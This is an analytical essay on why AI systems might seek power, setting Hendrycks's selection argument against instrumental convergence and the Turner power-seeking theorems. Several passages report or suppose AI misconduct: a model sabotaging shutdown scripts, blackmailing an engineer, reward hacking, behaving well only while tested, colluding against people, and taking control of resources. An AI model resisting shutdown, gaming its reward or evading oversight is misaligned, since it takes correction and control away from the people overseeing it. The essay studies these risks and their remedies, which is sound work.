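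Hendrycks says that relying on very intelligent AIs to work out that harming people is wrong means accepting that reason can discover moral truths, that those truths are good for people, and that AIs will act on them. A utilitarian AI, which seeks the greatest total pleasure, might replace people with digital minds that use less space and energy. An AI that followed Kant might refuse to kill or lie to us but not care whether we flourish. And an AI could know what was right and still do something else, as people often do. These are good reasons not to rely on morality emerging by itself, but they give no reason to think that selection would remove a concern for people that developers had managed to train into a system.

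### The proposed countermeasures

Hendrycks is more hopeful about incentives, consciences and institutions, though he thinks each has serious flaws. He recommends using many safeguards with different weaknesses, so that some can catch what others miss.

Training can shape an AI's motives by rewarding good behaviour, but it is easy to reward the wrong thing. Hendrycks tells of a dog in Paris that got a steak for rescuing a child from the Seine in 1908, then another for a second rescue, until people realised that it was pushing children in. An AI that was supposed to win a boat race instead scored more points by going round in circles and hitting the same three targets. Pursuing any single goal too far could also damage other values. Hendrycks therefore suggests a "moral parliament", in which an AI simulates delegates for different moral theories. If people thought utilitarianism 40% likely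 to be right, it would get 40% of the delegates. Utilitarian delegates might agree not to replace people if Kantian delegates agreed to maximise people's wellbeing.

People can only reward behaviour that they notice. Volkswagen's engineers installed software that reduced a car's emissions during official tests, and an AI could likewise behave well only while people were testing it. According to the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, whom Hendrycks cites, human societies have punished aggression for thousands of generations without eliminating it, partly because aggressive people restrain themselves when they might be caught. Such concealment is also Hendrycks's best argument against relying on domestication, since breeders cannot select against a trait they never see.

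He therefore wants constraints inside the AI as well. One is an artificial conscience, a separate module that would block any immoral actions an agent is considering. Researchers could also inspect a network's inner workings for signs of deception, perhaps with the help of other networks. Requiring AIs to be honest would help less than it seems, because a system might sincerely believe that a dangerous plan was safe.

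The most ambitious proposal is an "AI Leviathan", named after Thomas Hobbes's term for a state strong enough to keep the peace. AIs and people would band together to stop any AI that tried to dominate the rest, much as human groups have resisted tyrants. Hendrycks concedes that this would fail if one AI were stronger than all the others combined, and that it would be catastrophic if the AIs colluded against people. Collusion is a particular problem for his proposal because he expects AIs to favour one another. He suggests making the AIs dependent on people, but warns that they may eventually evolve ways around any such arrangement.

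Hendrycks also calls for rules like those in aviation, where regulators approve new aircraft before they enter service. He wants to avoid giving AIs rights for the next several decades, so that people remain free to decide which systems survive. Above all, he urges companies and countries to cooperate to remove the competitive pressure. Hendrycks and colleagues think the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe, one from which humanity could not recover, is a failure to coordinate and stop AI races. International agreement would address the first premise directly, so it would matter less whether the second was true.

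### What Hendrycks has said since

Hendrycks has since tried to describe a relationship with AI that could last without permanent control. Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, proposes that an agent should care about others according to how much of its own "pattern" they carry, meaning roughly the memories, relationships and traits that make it what it is. The agent tries to maximise

*S* = Σ *c*ᵢ*w*ᵢ

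where *w*ᵢ is the wellbeing of individual *i* and *c*ᵢ is that individual's connectedness to the agent, from 0 to 1. An egoist gives itself a *c* of 1 and everyone else 0, and a utilitarian gives everyone 1. In Hendrycks's preferred version, individuals who carry the same information share the credit for it. If only one AI and one person remember a conversation, each gets half the credit, but if a million models know the same fact, each gets a millionth.

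This leads to what Hendrycks calls "identity engineering". An AI that has worked with someone for years, and shares memories with them that exist nowhere else, would lose part of itself if that person came to harm. He therefore regards personalisation and privacy as safety measures, and distrusts huge models that treat hundreds of millions of users alike. He would withhold significant autonomy from AIs until they had become part of society in this way. He also expects an AI with this outlook to be less troubled by being turned off, as long as its pattern survived elsewhere.

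The formula resembles Hamilton's rule, since both give more weight to benefits for individuals closely connected to the agent. But relatedness in Hamilton's rule depends on the trait that selection is spreading, while connectedness counts shared information of many kinds. An AI's memories of a user, for example, do not necessarily help it spread. AIs without such attachments could displace those that have them if they were cheaper or faster, which is the problem Hendrycks identified in 2023.

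Hendrycks's predictions about AI values have changed more than his concern about competition. In 2023 he warned of "fitness convergence", in which competing AIs gradually give up every value except their own propagation. He now predicts that highly capable AIs will converge on caring about connected wellbeing. Part of his evidence is a 2025 study led by Mantas Mazeika, which he says found that more capable AIs have more coherent preferences and resist arbitrary changes to their values. This suggests that their values may become stable, but stable values could be bad for people. He still cites his 2023 paper on the danger that economic forces will gradually erode human influence.

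*Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible* criticizes the new theory on ethical grounds. It argues that the theory divides concern among copies of a person, so if enough copies of a suffering person already existed, creating quadrillions more would be barely bad.

*Suicidal Compassion* (2026), an AI Frontiers essay that recommends Eigenism, warns that some developers might want AI to replace people, a further danger that does not depend on competition. It cites an estimate by the researcher Andrew Critch that about 5% of AI professionals would accept human extinction because they think AIs will be fitter, and about 10% because they think AIs will be morally superior. If such people choose which systems to build, they may not try to select against the traits that Hendrycks fears.

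### How the argument differs from Hinton's

In Hinton's example of the two chatbots, the AIs compete for computing power, and in his 2026 version companies race to build the smartest system. Hendrycks combines the two from the start, with competition among companies and armies determining which AI designs they copy. His AIs do not have to seize anything for themselves until late in the story.

Hendrycks also thinks selection has already begun. He and his colleagues give the example of social media companies, which keep and refine the recommendation algorithms that hold users' attention and discard the rest. Hinton, speaking at Oxford in 2024, described evolution starting once superintelligences compete. Hinton's example also assumes that one chatbot is slightly more self-interested from the start, while Hendrycks's argument requires only that systems vary in how they behave and that there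 is a reason why the more selfish ones spread.

For the same reason, Hendrycks does not have to assume superintelligence to explain how selfish traits become common or why people hand over more and more decisions, but he needs something close to it to explain why people could not take control back. To support this last step, he quotes Hinton's remark that less intelligent things have no good record of controlling more intelligent ones, which he quotes again in *Eigenism*. People might also be unable to take control back from less capable systems they depended on, for example if turning them off would also cut off the electricity.

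By 2026 Hinton and Hendrycks were both using the bond between parent and child as a model for living with more capable AIs. Hinton wants developers to build something like a maternal instinct into AI, while Hendrycks hopes AIs will become attached to particular people through a shared history with them.

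## How does the older argument reach power-seeking without competition?

The older argument, instrumental convergence, applies even to a single AI system that can plan, whereas Hendrycks's argument requires a population of systems in which the more selfish ones spread. Whatever a system's final goal is, it will usually achieve less of that goal if someone switches it off, changes its goal or leaves it short of resources. It therefore has a reason to prevent all three, even if it has no rivals and doesn't value survival for its own sake. Hinton gives a short version of this argument when he talks about subgoals.

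### A robot that only plays chess

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) described several "drives" that he expected in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design. He used the word to mean a tendency that a system will have unless its designers explicitly counteract it. The claim leaves open how hard it would be to counteract these drives.

In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a March 2008 conference presentation, Omohundro (2009) illustrates the drives with a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot can't play if it is turned off, so it will try to stop anyone from doing that. More computers would help it play, so it will try to break into other machines and copy itself. Nothing in its goal counts against hurting people, though it doesn't hate anyone. Omohundro compares it to "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

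The robot also has a strong reason to improve itself, because a better algorithm would help in every later game. But a botched improvement that changed its goal would do lasting damage by the robot's current standards. Omohundro therefore expects such systems to work out exactly what their goals are and guard them. For example, an agent that loves books would resist an arsonist's attempt to turn it into one that burns them. He also doesn't think designers could simply forbid self-improvement. If they gave a system a revulsion to changing its own code, it might build other agents to do the computations it could not do itself.

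Competition plays a supporting role in the talk. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles, wasting time and energy, and anyone who notices can make money from it. Markets and natural selection put such agents at a disadvantage, which pushes agents towards consistent pursuit of their goals. But this pressure only acts on weaknesses that some rival is already exploiting. A self-improving AI could examine itself for every possible weakness and remove each one that was worth the effort to fix. On this account, self-examination is a more thorough way than competition to produce a consistent, goal-directed agent.

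That last step is open to doubt. Bostrom later pointed out that an agent that expects to meet no clever bookmakers loses little by having a few incoherent beliefs and saves the effort of fixing them.

### Almost any goal, much the same means

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) divided the argument into two theses. According to the orthogonality thesis, how intelligent a system is puts almost no limit on what its final goal could be. Intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. A superintelligence's only final goal could in principle be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to calculate the digits of pi forever.

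The thesis contradicts the expectation that a sufficiently intelligent system will work out what is right and then do it. Bostrom appeals to David Hume's view that beliefs cannot motivate anyone without some desire, but his argument does not depend on it. Even if a fully rational being would have to act morally, a system could be very good at planning but lack something else that full rationality requires. Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple system could not hold very complicated goals, and an intelligent system with a strong desire to become stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

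Orthogonality is a claim about which minds are possible, and it does not imply that strange goals are likely or that a system with one would do harm. The prediction of harm comes from instrumental convergence, the thesis that some things would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Bostrom lists survival, keeping one's final goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources.

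He qualifies several of these. Software that can copy itself may place little value on the survival of any one copy, as long as something with the same goal carries on. An agent might also change its own goals deliberately, for example by making promise-keeping a final goal and letting others verify this so that they would trust it in a bargain. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, go further and argue that rationality about means does not require an agent to preserve its goals at all. If they are right, goal preservation drops off the list, but the reasons to seek survival and resources remain.

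The argument about resources matters most here, because greed is the trait people most readily attribute to rivalry. Bostrom calls it entirely unwarranted to infer, from the fact that much human accumulation is about status, that a superintelligence with no society to impress would probably stop once it had enough to run on. Extra matter and energy could let it think faster, make backups and build defences. Advanced technology would also make them easy to acquire, since a single self-reproducing space probe could start settling a large part of the universe. Even an agent that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could use more resources to check and recheck that it had made 32. That example assumes that another check sacrifices nothing the agent cares about and that it has nothing better to do. An agent that put even a small value on leaving things alone would eventually stop.

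Rivals can weaken this reason to expand. If others have already claimed everything within reach, a latecomer has nothing left to colonise, and Bostrom says the strategic considerations among several superintelligences are not well understood. His clearest case of unlimited acquisition is therefore an agent with no serious rivals, whereas Hinton's argument requires two competing chatbots.

In this argument, people are possible threats to the agent and physical resources it could use. An agent that calculates pi might cooperate with people until it could get more digits without them. So its good behaviour while it was weak would be poor evidence of how it would behave later.

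In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin objects that an argument of this kind needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal. The phrase "more likely" is unclear without a point of comparison, because having a resource may make success more likely than having nothing, but less likely than spending the same effort on the goal directly.

### A theorem about keeping options open

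In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) try to replace intuitions about chess robots with proofs. They use Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves among a finite number of states and receives a reward in each. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible.

A small example shows how the result works. An agent stands in front of two doors. One leads to permanent shutdown. The other leads to a hallway, from which the agent can go to a library, a garden or a workshop and stay there forever. The agent is patient, so only where it ends up matters. Nobody knows what it values, so each ranking of the four outcomes is equally likely.

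There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 possible rankings. Shutdown comes first in six of them, and in the other 18 the agent does best by going through the hallway, so avoiding shutdown is optimal in three-quarters of the rankings. With *n* rooms instead of three, the proportion is *n*/(*n* + 1), which is 99% for 99 rooms. The tendency to avoid shutdown arises entirely because staying on leads to several outcomes and shutdown is only one, not because the agent fears shutdown.

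The argument also depends on the agent being patient. An agent that cared only about the next state would compare shutdown with the hallway and prefer each half the time.

The theorem covers much more complicated environments and does not assume that all rankings are equally likely. Turner and colleagues take any set of rewards and consider all the ways of reassigning them among the states. If one group of final outcomes contains a copy of another group, and perhaps some extras, then at least as many reassignments favour the first group as the second. It follows that, for patient agents, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid a state they cannot leave, such as shutdown. In the video game Pac-Man, most reward functions make it optimal for the player to avoid being killed by a ghost immediately, including ones unrelated to the game's score.

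Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. In symbols,

Power(*s*) = (1 − *γ*)/*γ* × E[*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

where *s* is the agent's current state and *γ*, between 0 and 1, is how much weight it gives to each later step compared with the one before. *V*(*s*) is the most reward it could collect from *s* onwards, *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s* now, and E is the average over all the goals it might have. Subtracting *R*(*s*) leaves out the present, which the agent cannot change, and the fraction at the front stops the total from growing without limit as *γ* approaches 1. If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 0.5. The hallway has a power of 0.75, because that is the average value of the best of three random numbers.

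This falls well short of proving that AI systems would take over. Turner and colleagues conjecture that very patient optimal agents would gather resources at other agents' expense, but say they do not yet formally understand when power-seeking takes power away from others. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that the theorem addresses the wrong step, because it suggests that a system with dangerous aims would resist being switched off, while the worry about takeover first needs a reason to expect such aims. Turner had already softened an earlier version of the claim in *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, after finding that one of the links between power and instrumental convergence was partly tautological.

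### Developers do not choose goals at random

The two-door calculation treats every ranking as equally likely, but developers train AI systems towards particular goals. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that it may be hard to find one that does not reward harmful power-seeking.

Thorstad thinks the concession defeats any forecast based on counting. A person might be able to help an old lady across the road, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and value these outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500. If we shuffled the four values at random, a crime would have the highest value three times out of four. But nobody concludes that this person was lucky not to become a criminal, because upbringing and moral understanding produced the values. Adding more possible crimes to the list would hardly make the person more dangerous.

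Thorstad also applies the counting to a case where it favors a harmless outcome. The designers replace shutdown with "Dreamland", a large group of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move among but never leave. If Dreamland has nine states and the hallway still leads to three rooms, an agent with a random ranking would enter Dreamland nine times out of 12. Either we can make most AI systems safe by telling them about Dreamland, or a sensible agent would see that the nine states are much the same, in which case the number of states was never a good guide to what the agent would do.

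These objections are good reasons not to treat the three-in-four figure as a forecast. They are weaker against the original argument, because the chess robot's designers chose its goal of playing chess, and that goal led it to resist shutdown. Random rankings represent our ignorance of the goal, but the reason to survive comes from having a goal that the system can pursue only while switched on. To remove the problem, training must also give the system something that outweighs this reason, such as a strong wish to let people correct it.

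Whether training does this reliably is an empirical question, and it sometimes fails in odd ways. Thorstad describes a system that was supposed to stack a red brick on a blue one. Its reward depended on how high the top of the red brick was when the system let go, so it learned to stand the red brick on end and let it fall. Another system, trained to open chests with keys, came to value the keys themselves. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests.

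Thorstad replies that these were simple systems, and that language models understand what people mean. When OpenAI's GPT-4o was asked to imagine being a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible, it refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. The refusal is good evidence that the model could identify the right answer, but weaker evidence of what such a model would do partway through a long task, when it has access to real tools and the conflict between the task and everything else people care about is less obvious.

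Another objection is that the theorem concerns optimal policies, and training does not produce those. The behaviour a network learns in training need not aim at maximum reward. Turner and colleagues say that even superhuman policies are rarely optimal in complicated environments, although they expect their main conclusions to carry over. In later work Turner extended the results to other ways of making decisions, including settling for any option that is good enough. The extended results depend on whether changing a decision-maker's settings could redirect it towards many different outcomes. This answers the objection about optimality, but the argument still counts possible settings, and developers don't choose those at random either.

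### Wanting some power and wanting all of it

Thorstad separates three claims that writers on the subject often conflate: that power would be useful to many agents, that many agents would pursue it, and that many would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, people would permanently lose control. The first two can be true without the third. Most people would find more money useful, and most pursue it to some extent, but few would rob a bank even if they were sure of getting away with it, because they also care about fairness, the law and other people.

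Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, similarly argues that pursuing power can mean giving up other things an agent wants. Being a billionaire would help with many goals, but most people do not try to become one because they would rather spend the time on something else. An AI system that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to hoard resources or acquire advanced technology, because doing so would delay the milk. How much a superintelligence would give up by pursuing power depends on what it wants. The reply that it would give up very little therefore assumes some knowledge of its desires, which orthogonality was supposed to rule out.

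Gallow then grants the assumption that an agent's desires are random. In a single choice between two actions, such an agent is equally likely to prefer either. If it has *n* options, each has at least a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of being chosen, which is 25% for three options and 12.5% for four. This minimum applies to peaceful and destructive options alike. It holds because the agent may care about how it reaches an outcome as well as the outcome itself. An agent that loves calculating pi, for example, might not want to stop calculating for long enough to turn people into computers.

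Gallow does find that random agents lean towards actions that leave less to chance, preserve their present desires, and give them more choices later. The last tendency fits the example of the two doors, where the agent was more likely to choose the hallway because it led to three rooms. If the hallway had led to only one room, the agent would have been equally likely to choose either door. But having more choices is not the same as surviving or gathering resources. A new and disruptive agent might make the future less predictable by staying alive, so a preference for leaving less to chance could even count against survival. Gallow concludes that these tendencies give at best weak support for expecting catastrophe.

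Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to the older argument. Tarsney counts an agent as having more power when it can bring about a wider range of outcomes, or of probabilities of outcomes. If one position allows everything that another does and something more, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose it. If that position widens the range in every direction, the agent will almost certainly choose it. Survival often widens an agent's range, because an agent that stays on can usually do nothing and get the same result as if it were off.

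But most real choices involve giving up some options to gain others, and which position an agent prefers then depends on its goal. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One position gives the agent the power to rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. Another gives it the power to raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. An agent that is happy with everything except one disaster prefers the first position, because it can avoid the disaster for certain instead of with probability 5/6. An agent that cares about only one outcome prefers the second, because its chance of success is 1/2 instead of 1/3. Tarsney proves that, without more information about an agent's goals, no complete ranking of positions by power can predict which one it is more likely to choose.

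The difficulty shrinks as the available power grows. Whatever its goals, an agent would have little reason to turn down the power to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty, unless its prospects were already excellent or the attempt required great sacrifices. Tarsney therefore expects instrumental convergence to predict more about a superintelligence with a good chance of near-total power than about an AI system in a world like ours, where there are many other agents, grabbing power is risky, and even the strongest agent can't control everything.

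Even then, one agent can gain power without leaving everyone else with less. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that any one of them could decide the toppings. Each has complete power over the order without reducing anyone else's. Agents compete for power when they want different things and will not give way. An AI system that wanted what people want, or that deferred to them, could be very powerful without taking control from them.

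Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI systems with countries, which seek power but do not always destroy their rivals, perhaps because they care at least a little about people elsewhere. This is a reasonable answer to predictions of extinction, but it is less reassuring about loss of control, since a country can subdue its neighbours without wishing them harm. A slight concern for people might keep an AI system from killing them without making it give up a decision it thought it could make better.

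### Evidence from shutdown tests

By 2025 researchers could test part of the argument on real systems. Palisade Research gave language models a series of simple maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut down the computer. The models could run commands on that computer, so they could interfere with the shutdown. *Power-Seeking AI*, a research summary, reports that OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown 79% of the time without instructions to allow it, and 7% of the time with them.

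Such behaviour could have at least three causes. The model may have worked out that it needed to stay on to finish the problems, which is the instrumental reasoning Omohundro and Bostrom described. It may have been imitating the many stories in its training text in which a computer refuses to be switched off. Or training that rewarded finishing tasks may have given it a habit of getting past obstacles, so that it treated the shutdown much like a missing file.

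The drop from 79% to 7% counts against a firm attachment to survival, because an agent with a strong drive to stay on would not usually allow shutdown just because it was asked to. Over-persistence explains the drop more easily. Without the instruction to allow shutdown, the model had a task to finish and no clear sign that the shutdown mattered more. The remaining 7% is harder to explain this way, because the model acted against a direct request, although it may have been weighing one instruction against another.

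Over-persistence and instrumental reasoning also partly overlap. The chess robot resists shutdown because shutdown would end its games, and a model that disables a shutdown script to finish its maths problems is doing something similar, whether or not it considers its own future. The two would lead to different behaviour in other situations. Resistance that comes from a habit of clearing obstacles should stop once the task is finished, whereas an agent planning for later goals might still resist. If a model were imitating fiction, its resistance should vary with how closely the scene resembled a familiar story, even when staying on would not help it.

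The blackmail case that Hinton described to Thompson is similarly mixed. Hinton's explanation is that the model learned the method by imitating text from the internet, and that its motive came from instrumental reasoning. A goal, a threat to that goal and a way to respond were enough to produce the behaviour, with no rival AI system involved. But a model could blackmail an engineer or disable a script in a test without any plan beyond its current task, and both acts are much smaller than gathering power over the long term.

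## What does the appeal to selection add to the older argument?

The selection argument requires more premises than the older argument from instrumental convergence, and they are worth adding only if they explain something the older argument can't. The table compares the older argument with Hinton's and Hendrycks's arguments.

| | Instrumental convergence | Hinton | Hendrycks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does the drive for power come from? | Planning, because power helps with almost any goal | A slight self-interest that grows as it wins computing power | Companies and armies copy whatever succeeds, and selfish systems tend to succeed |
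| Does it take several AIs? | No | Yes, at least two | Yes, a varied population |
| Must the AIs plan? | Yes | Only if they take computing power for themselves | Not for selfish behaviour to spread |
| Is self-interest a final or an instrumental goal? | Instrumental | Could be either | Could be either, or no goal at all |
| Who is at fault? | Developers who gave an AI the wrong goal | Companies that race for intelligence and neglect kindness | All the competitors together, since each responds to the others |
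| What is the remedy? | AIs that accept correction | AIs that care about people, and benevolent AIs to police the rest | Safeguards inside AIs, and agreements that reduce competition |
| What would count against it? | Capable AIs with long-term goals that have no tendency to resist shutdown | Self-interested AIs that lose computing power to more obliging ones | Competition that still rewards serving people after they stop checking |

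### Drives that nobody designed

Hendrycks argues that AIs can end up selfish even if no developer designs them to be. The older argument also implies this, since nobody designed Omohundro's chess robot to resist being turned off.

Selection could, however, produce a drive to survive for its own sake. Suppose an AI's only goal is to reduce a city's traffic, and its owner offers to replace it with a better system. If it resists shutdown only for the sake of its goal, it should accept the replacement, because its successor will reduce traffic further. Evolution, by contrast, has given animals a fear of death that persists even when their death would be useful. If companies repeatedly kept the AIs that talked them out of a replacement, they might end up with AIs that resisted being replaced even when a successor would do the job better.

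Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, claims that AI has no evolved drives. Even if that is true of today's systems, their descendants could develop such drives in this way. But the companies would have to keep rewarding the habit, and developers would have to fail to train it out.

### Systems that do not plan

Selection, unlike instrumental convergence, applies even to a program that cannot foresee being switched off. Hendrycks notes that TikTok's competitors have copied it by pushing addictive short clips onto their own users, so the design spread without any software planning it.

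Selection therefore extends the worry to simpler systems and to the years before superintelligence. Such systems are less dangerous, however, because a program that can't plan can't anticipate a ban or hide from one. Hendrycks's most extreme example of something harmful that spreads without planning is Nazism, which he treats as a set of ideas that passed from person to person even though millions of Germans died as a result. Most of the harm depended on planning by the people who held those ideas. Simple AI systems would likewise do the most damage if people came to depend on them, or if more capable systems inherited their behavior.

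### When one careful developer is not enough

Hendrycks also argues that it would not be enough for some developers to build altruistic AIs, because others would build less altruistic ones that outcompete them. The older argument also allows for one careless developer to cause a catastrophe. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The Problem* (2024) predicts human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's methods. But in that argument the careless developer would have to build a system strong enough to overpower everyone else, including the careful developers' AIs. In Hendrycks's version, the careful developers' AIs could lose without being overpowered, just because they grow more slowly.

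How far careful AIs fall behind depends on how much care slows their growth. Suppose that careful and careless AIs start with equal resources, and that looking after people reduces the careful ones' growth rate by 2%. When the careless AIs' resources have grown 10,000-fold, the careful ones' have grown 10,000^0.98, or about 8,300-fold, and still make up 45% of the total. If care halves their growth rate, their resources have grown only 100-fold and make up about 1%. Care that slows growth only slightly could therefore survive a great deal of competition, provided that careless AIs do not attack the careful ones. Care would slow growth much more if it meant waiting for a person to approve every decision.

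The two arguments also differ in the remedy they imply. On the older argument, the problem is largely solved once every developer knows how to build AIs that accept correction, since nobody benefits from a system that takes over. On the selection argument, a developer who knows how to build such AIs may still not do so, because a product built with less care sells better. Governments would then have to change what competition rewards. Both arguments can justify regulation, though, and MIRI also calls for an aggressive policy response.

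### Is the appeal to selection redundant?

A critic could object that if capable AIs seek power whatever their goals, competition isn't needed to explain why they do, and if they don't, something else has to produce the self-interest that competition is supposed to spread. Hinton's example of the two chatbots explains only how self-interest grows, and he usually relies on subgoals to explain its origin.

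Hendrycks has a better answer. In his account, the differences come from customers, who set stricter or looser limits on their AIs. Mistakes in training could produce other differences. Neither source requires instrumental convergence. But an AI that breaks the law for its owner is still acting on the owner's behalf, and it takes a further step to conclude that it would also protect itself.

The dilemma also assumes that instrumental convergence either holds or fails completely. The objections from Gallow and Tarsney suggest an intermediate case, in which planning gives some AIs a reason to seek some power but gives many others little or none. Selection matters most in this case. Taking more power than a task requires could become common if it helps a few AIs spread, or disappear if developers notice and delete those AIs. The appeal to selection therefore replaces the question of what a planner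 would want with the question of what helps an AI spread, which researchers can investigate by looking at which systems companies keep and copy.

The two arguments can also reinforce each other. Domestication fails if AIs hide the traits people are trying to remove, and instrumental convergence explains why a capable AI would hide them.

### Losing control without selfish AIs

Perhaps the argument doesn't need AI systems to be selfish. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, Critch (2021) tells a story in which competition removes people from control although no AI sets out to seize it. Technology companies sell software that advises managers. The software does nearly all of a manager's job, and companies that keep human managers fall behind. The automated companies increasingly trade with one another, in digital currencies that regulators can't follow. They sell people excellent goods at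 very low prices, so it is hard to convince a court that they are doing harm. Even their boards can't tell whether the companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. By the time people see the danger, they depend on the companies too much to stop them. Eventually the companies use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines do not.

Critch tells the story again with engineers losing their jobs before managers do, and again with banks that keep up by automating. In the bank version, governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the automated companies and grow faster, so the stricter countries relax their rules or fall behind. Every version ends the same way, through what Critch calls a "robust agent-agnostic process", meaning one whose outcome hardly depends on who carries out which step. A group walking to a restaurant is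 an example. Different people take the lead along the way, and anyone who wanders off soon rejoins the others. It can be easier to persuade the whole group to go somewhere else than to persuade one member, and Critch suspects that fixing or shutting down a single AI or company can likewise be harder than changing the whole process.

Selection still operates in this story, but on companies and their ways of working. Critch offers two compatible explanations of the disaster, each with its own remedy. If we blame the many agents involved, we should give them all a strong preference against pushing people aside. If we blame competitive pressure, we should reduce it to a tolerable level and find more cooperative ways for companies to deal with one another. Critch thinks both remedies are valuable and arguably necessary.

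The weak point in the story is the role of the owners. An AI that really served a company's board would warn its members that they were all going to die, and governments have regulated companies over much smaller dangers. So either the AIs keep their boards happy while their goals drift away from what the boards want, or the owners understand the danger and still can't agree to stop. The older argument already covers the first possibility, because such AIs have the wrong goals. The second is a failure of coordination, which better AI design would not fix. That failure is less likely if only a few companies and governments have to agree.

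*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general reason to expect people to lose influence. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people to function. Companies need people to do the work and buy the products. In the US, wages have made up about 60% of the economy for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI did all this work more cheaply, people could still vote, strike and boycott, but strikes and boycotts would have much less force, and governments would have less reason to listen.

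Their closest historical parallel is the "rentier state", which is funded by income such as oil revenue and so depends less on its citizens. The parallel only partly supports their argument. Norway has remained a democracy despite decades of oil wealth, although its democratic institutions were well established before it found the oil. But an AI economy would reduce a state's dependence on its citizens more than oil does, since an oil state still needs human police.

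Kulveit and colleagues consider whether society's systems could keep one another in check, for example by having governments tax AI companies and distribute the money. They give three reasons for doubt. First, influence between systems can work against people as easily as for them, as when the tobacco industry used its wealth to shape policy and culture. Second, relying on one system to correct another can shift the problem to that system. If citizens live on state payments instead of supporting the state with their taxes, the state gains power over them. Third, the same incentives to replace people with AI exist everywhere.

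People might remain rich throughout this process. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people live comfortably but control a shrinking share of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they cannot afford land, energy or food because AIs make more profitable use of the same resources. Cheap AI labour alone would not turn the first into the second, because people who owned the AI companies could still direct the companies' spending. Owners would also have to hand over their decisions or lose the power to enforce their claims. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that *Gradual Disempowerment* and similar scenarios also assume that AI keeps improving without interruption.

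Each AI in this account may do exactly what its user asks, so solving the problem of the chess robot would not be enough. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how many major decisions AIs make, limiting AI influence, strengthening human control, and working out how to keep whole social systems aligned with human interests. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

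These accounts strengthen the case that competition could lead people to lose control, but they weaken the case for making selfishness central to the argument. Selfishness matters more to what happens to people afterwards. Once Butler's machines had taken over, they looked after their human servants because they needed them. Selfish AIs that no longer needed people would not have that reason to look after them.

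### Could rival AIs protect people?

Competition might also make people safer. An AI that tried to take over would threaten every other AI as well as people, so its rivals would have a reason to expose or resist it. On this view, the worst outcome is a single AI without rivals, and variety among AIs is a safeguard. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026) expects well-directed AI systems to be among the best defences against AI that others have built carelessly or used maliciously. He is the chief executive of Anthropic, which sells AI systems.

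But the rivals may care about stopping one another without caring about people. In a faster version of Critch's story, three automated organisations cover the Earth with factories. To avoid conflict, they divide the planet and the space above it into three sectors, one each. This balance of power works for the organisations, but humans die out. In the late nineteenth century, European powers likewise kept one another in check while dividing up most of Africa, whose inhabitants had no say.

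Rivalry among AIs protects people if they control something the rivals need, or if at least one strong AI is on their side. While people own the computers, an AI that helps them catch a dangerous rival may win more users and computing power. The AIs must also be different enough not to side with one another. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face sacrificed themselves for the group's success. Several copies of one model might therefore offer little more protection than a single copy.

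### Pacing AI development

If competition is the problem, the obvious remedy is an agreement to compete less recklessly. In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reproduces it with 1,224 signatories. The signatories warn that AI may soon automate AI research and improve faster than people can understand or control it. They say that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI development, but they do not call for a slowdown now.

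Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma. Each company does better by racing, whatever the others do, but all would be better off if they all slowed down. Jason Wolfe, an OpenAI employee who signed the letter, wrote that competition favours whoever will move fastest and take the most risk. This resembles Hendrycks's first premise, that competition undermines safety. The letter does not depend on his second premise, that selection favours selfish AIs, so someone worried about a single system with the wrong goal could also have signed it.

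In September, Amodei proposed a three-step plan. AI companies would give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, and democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. He hoped that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability would leave time to make it much safer.

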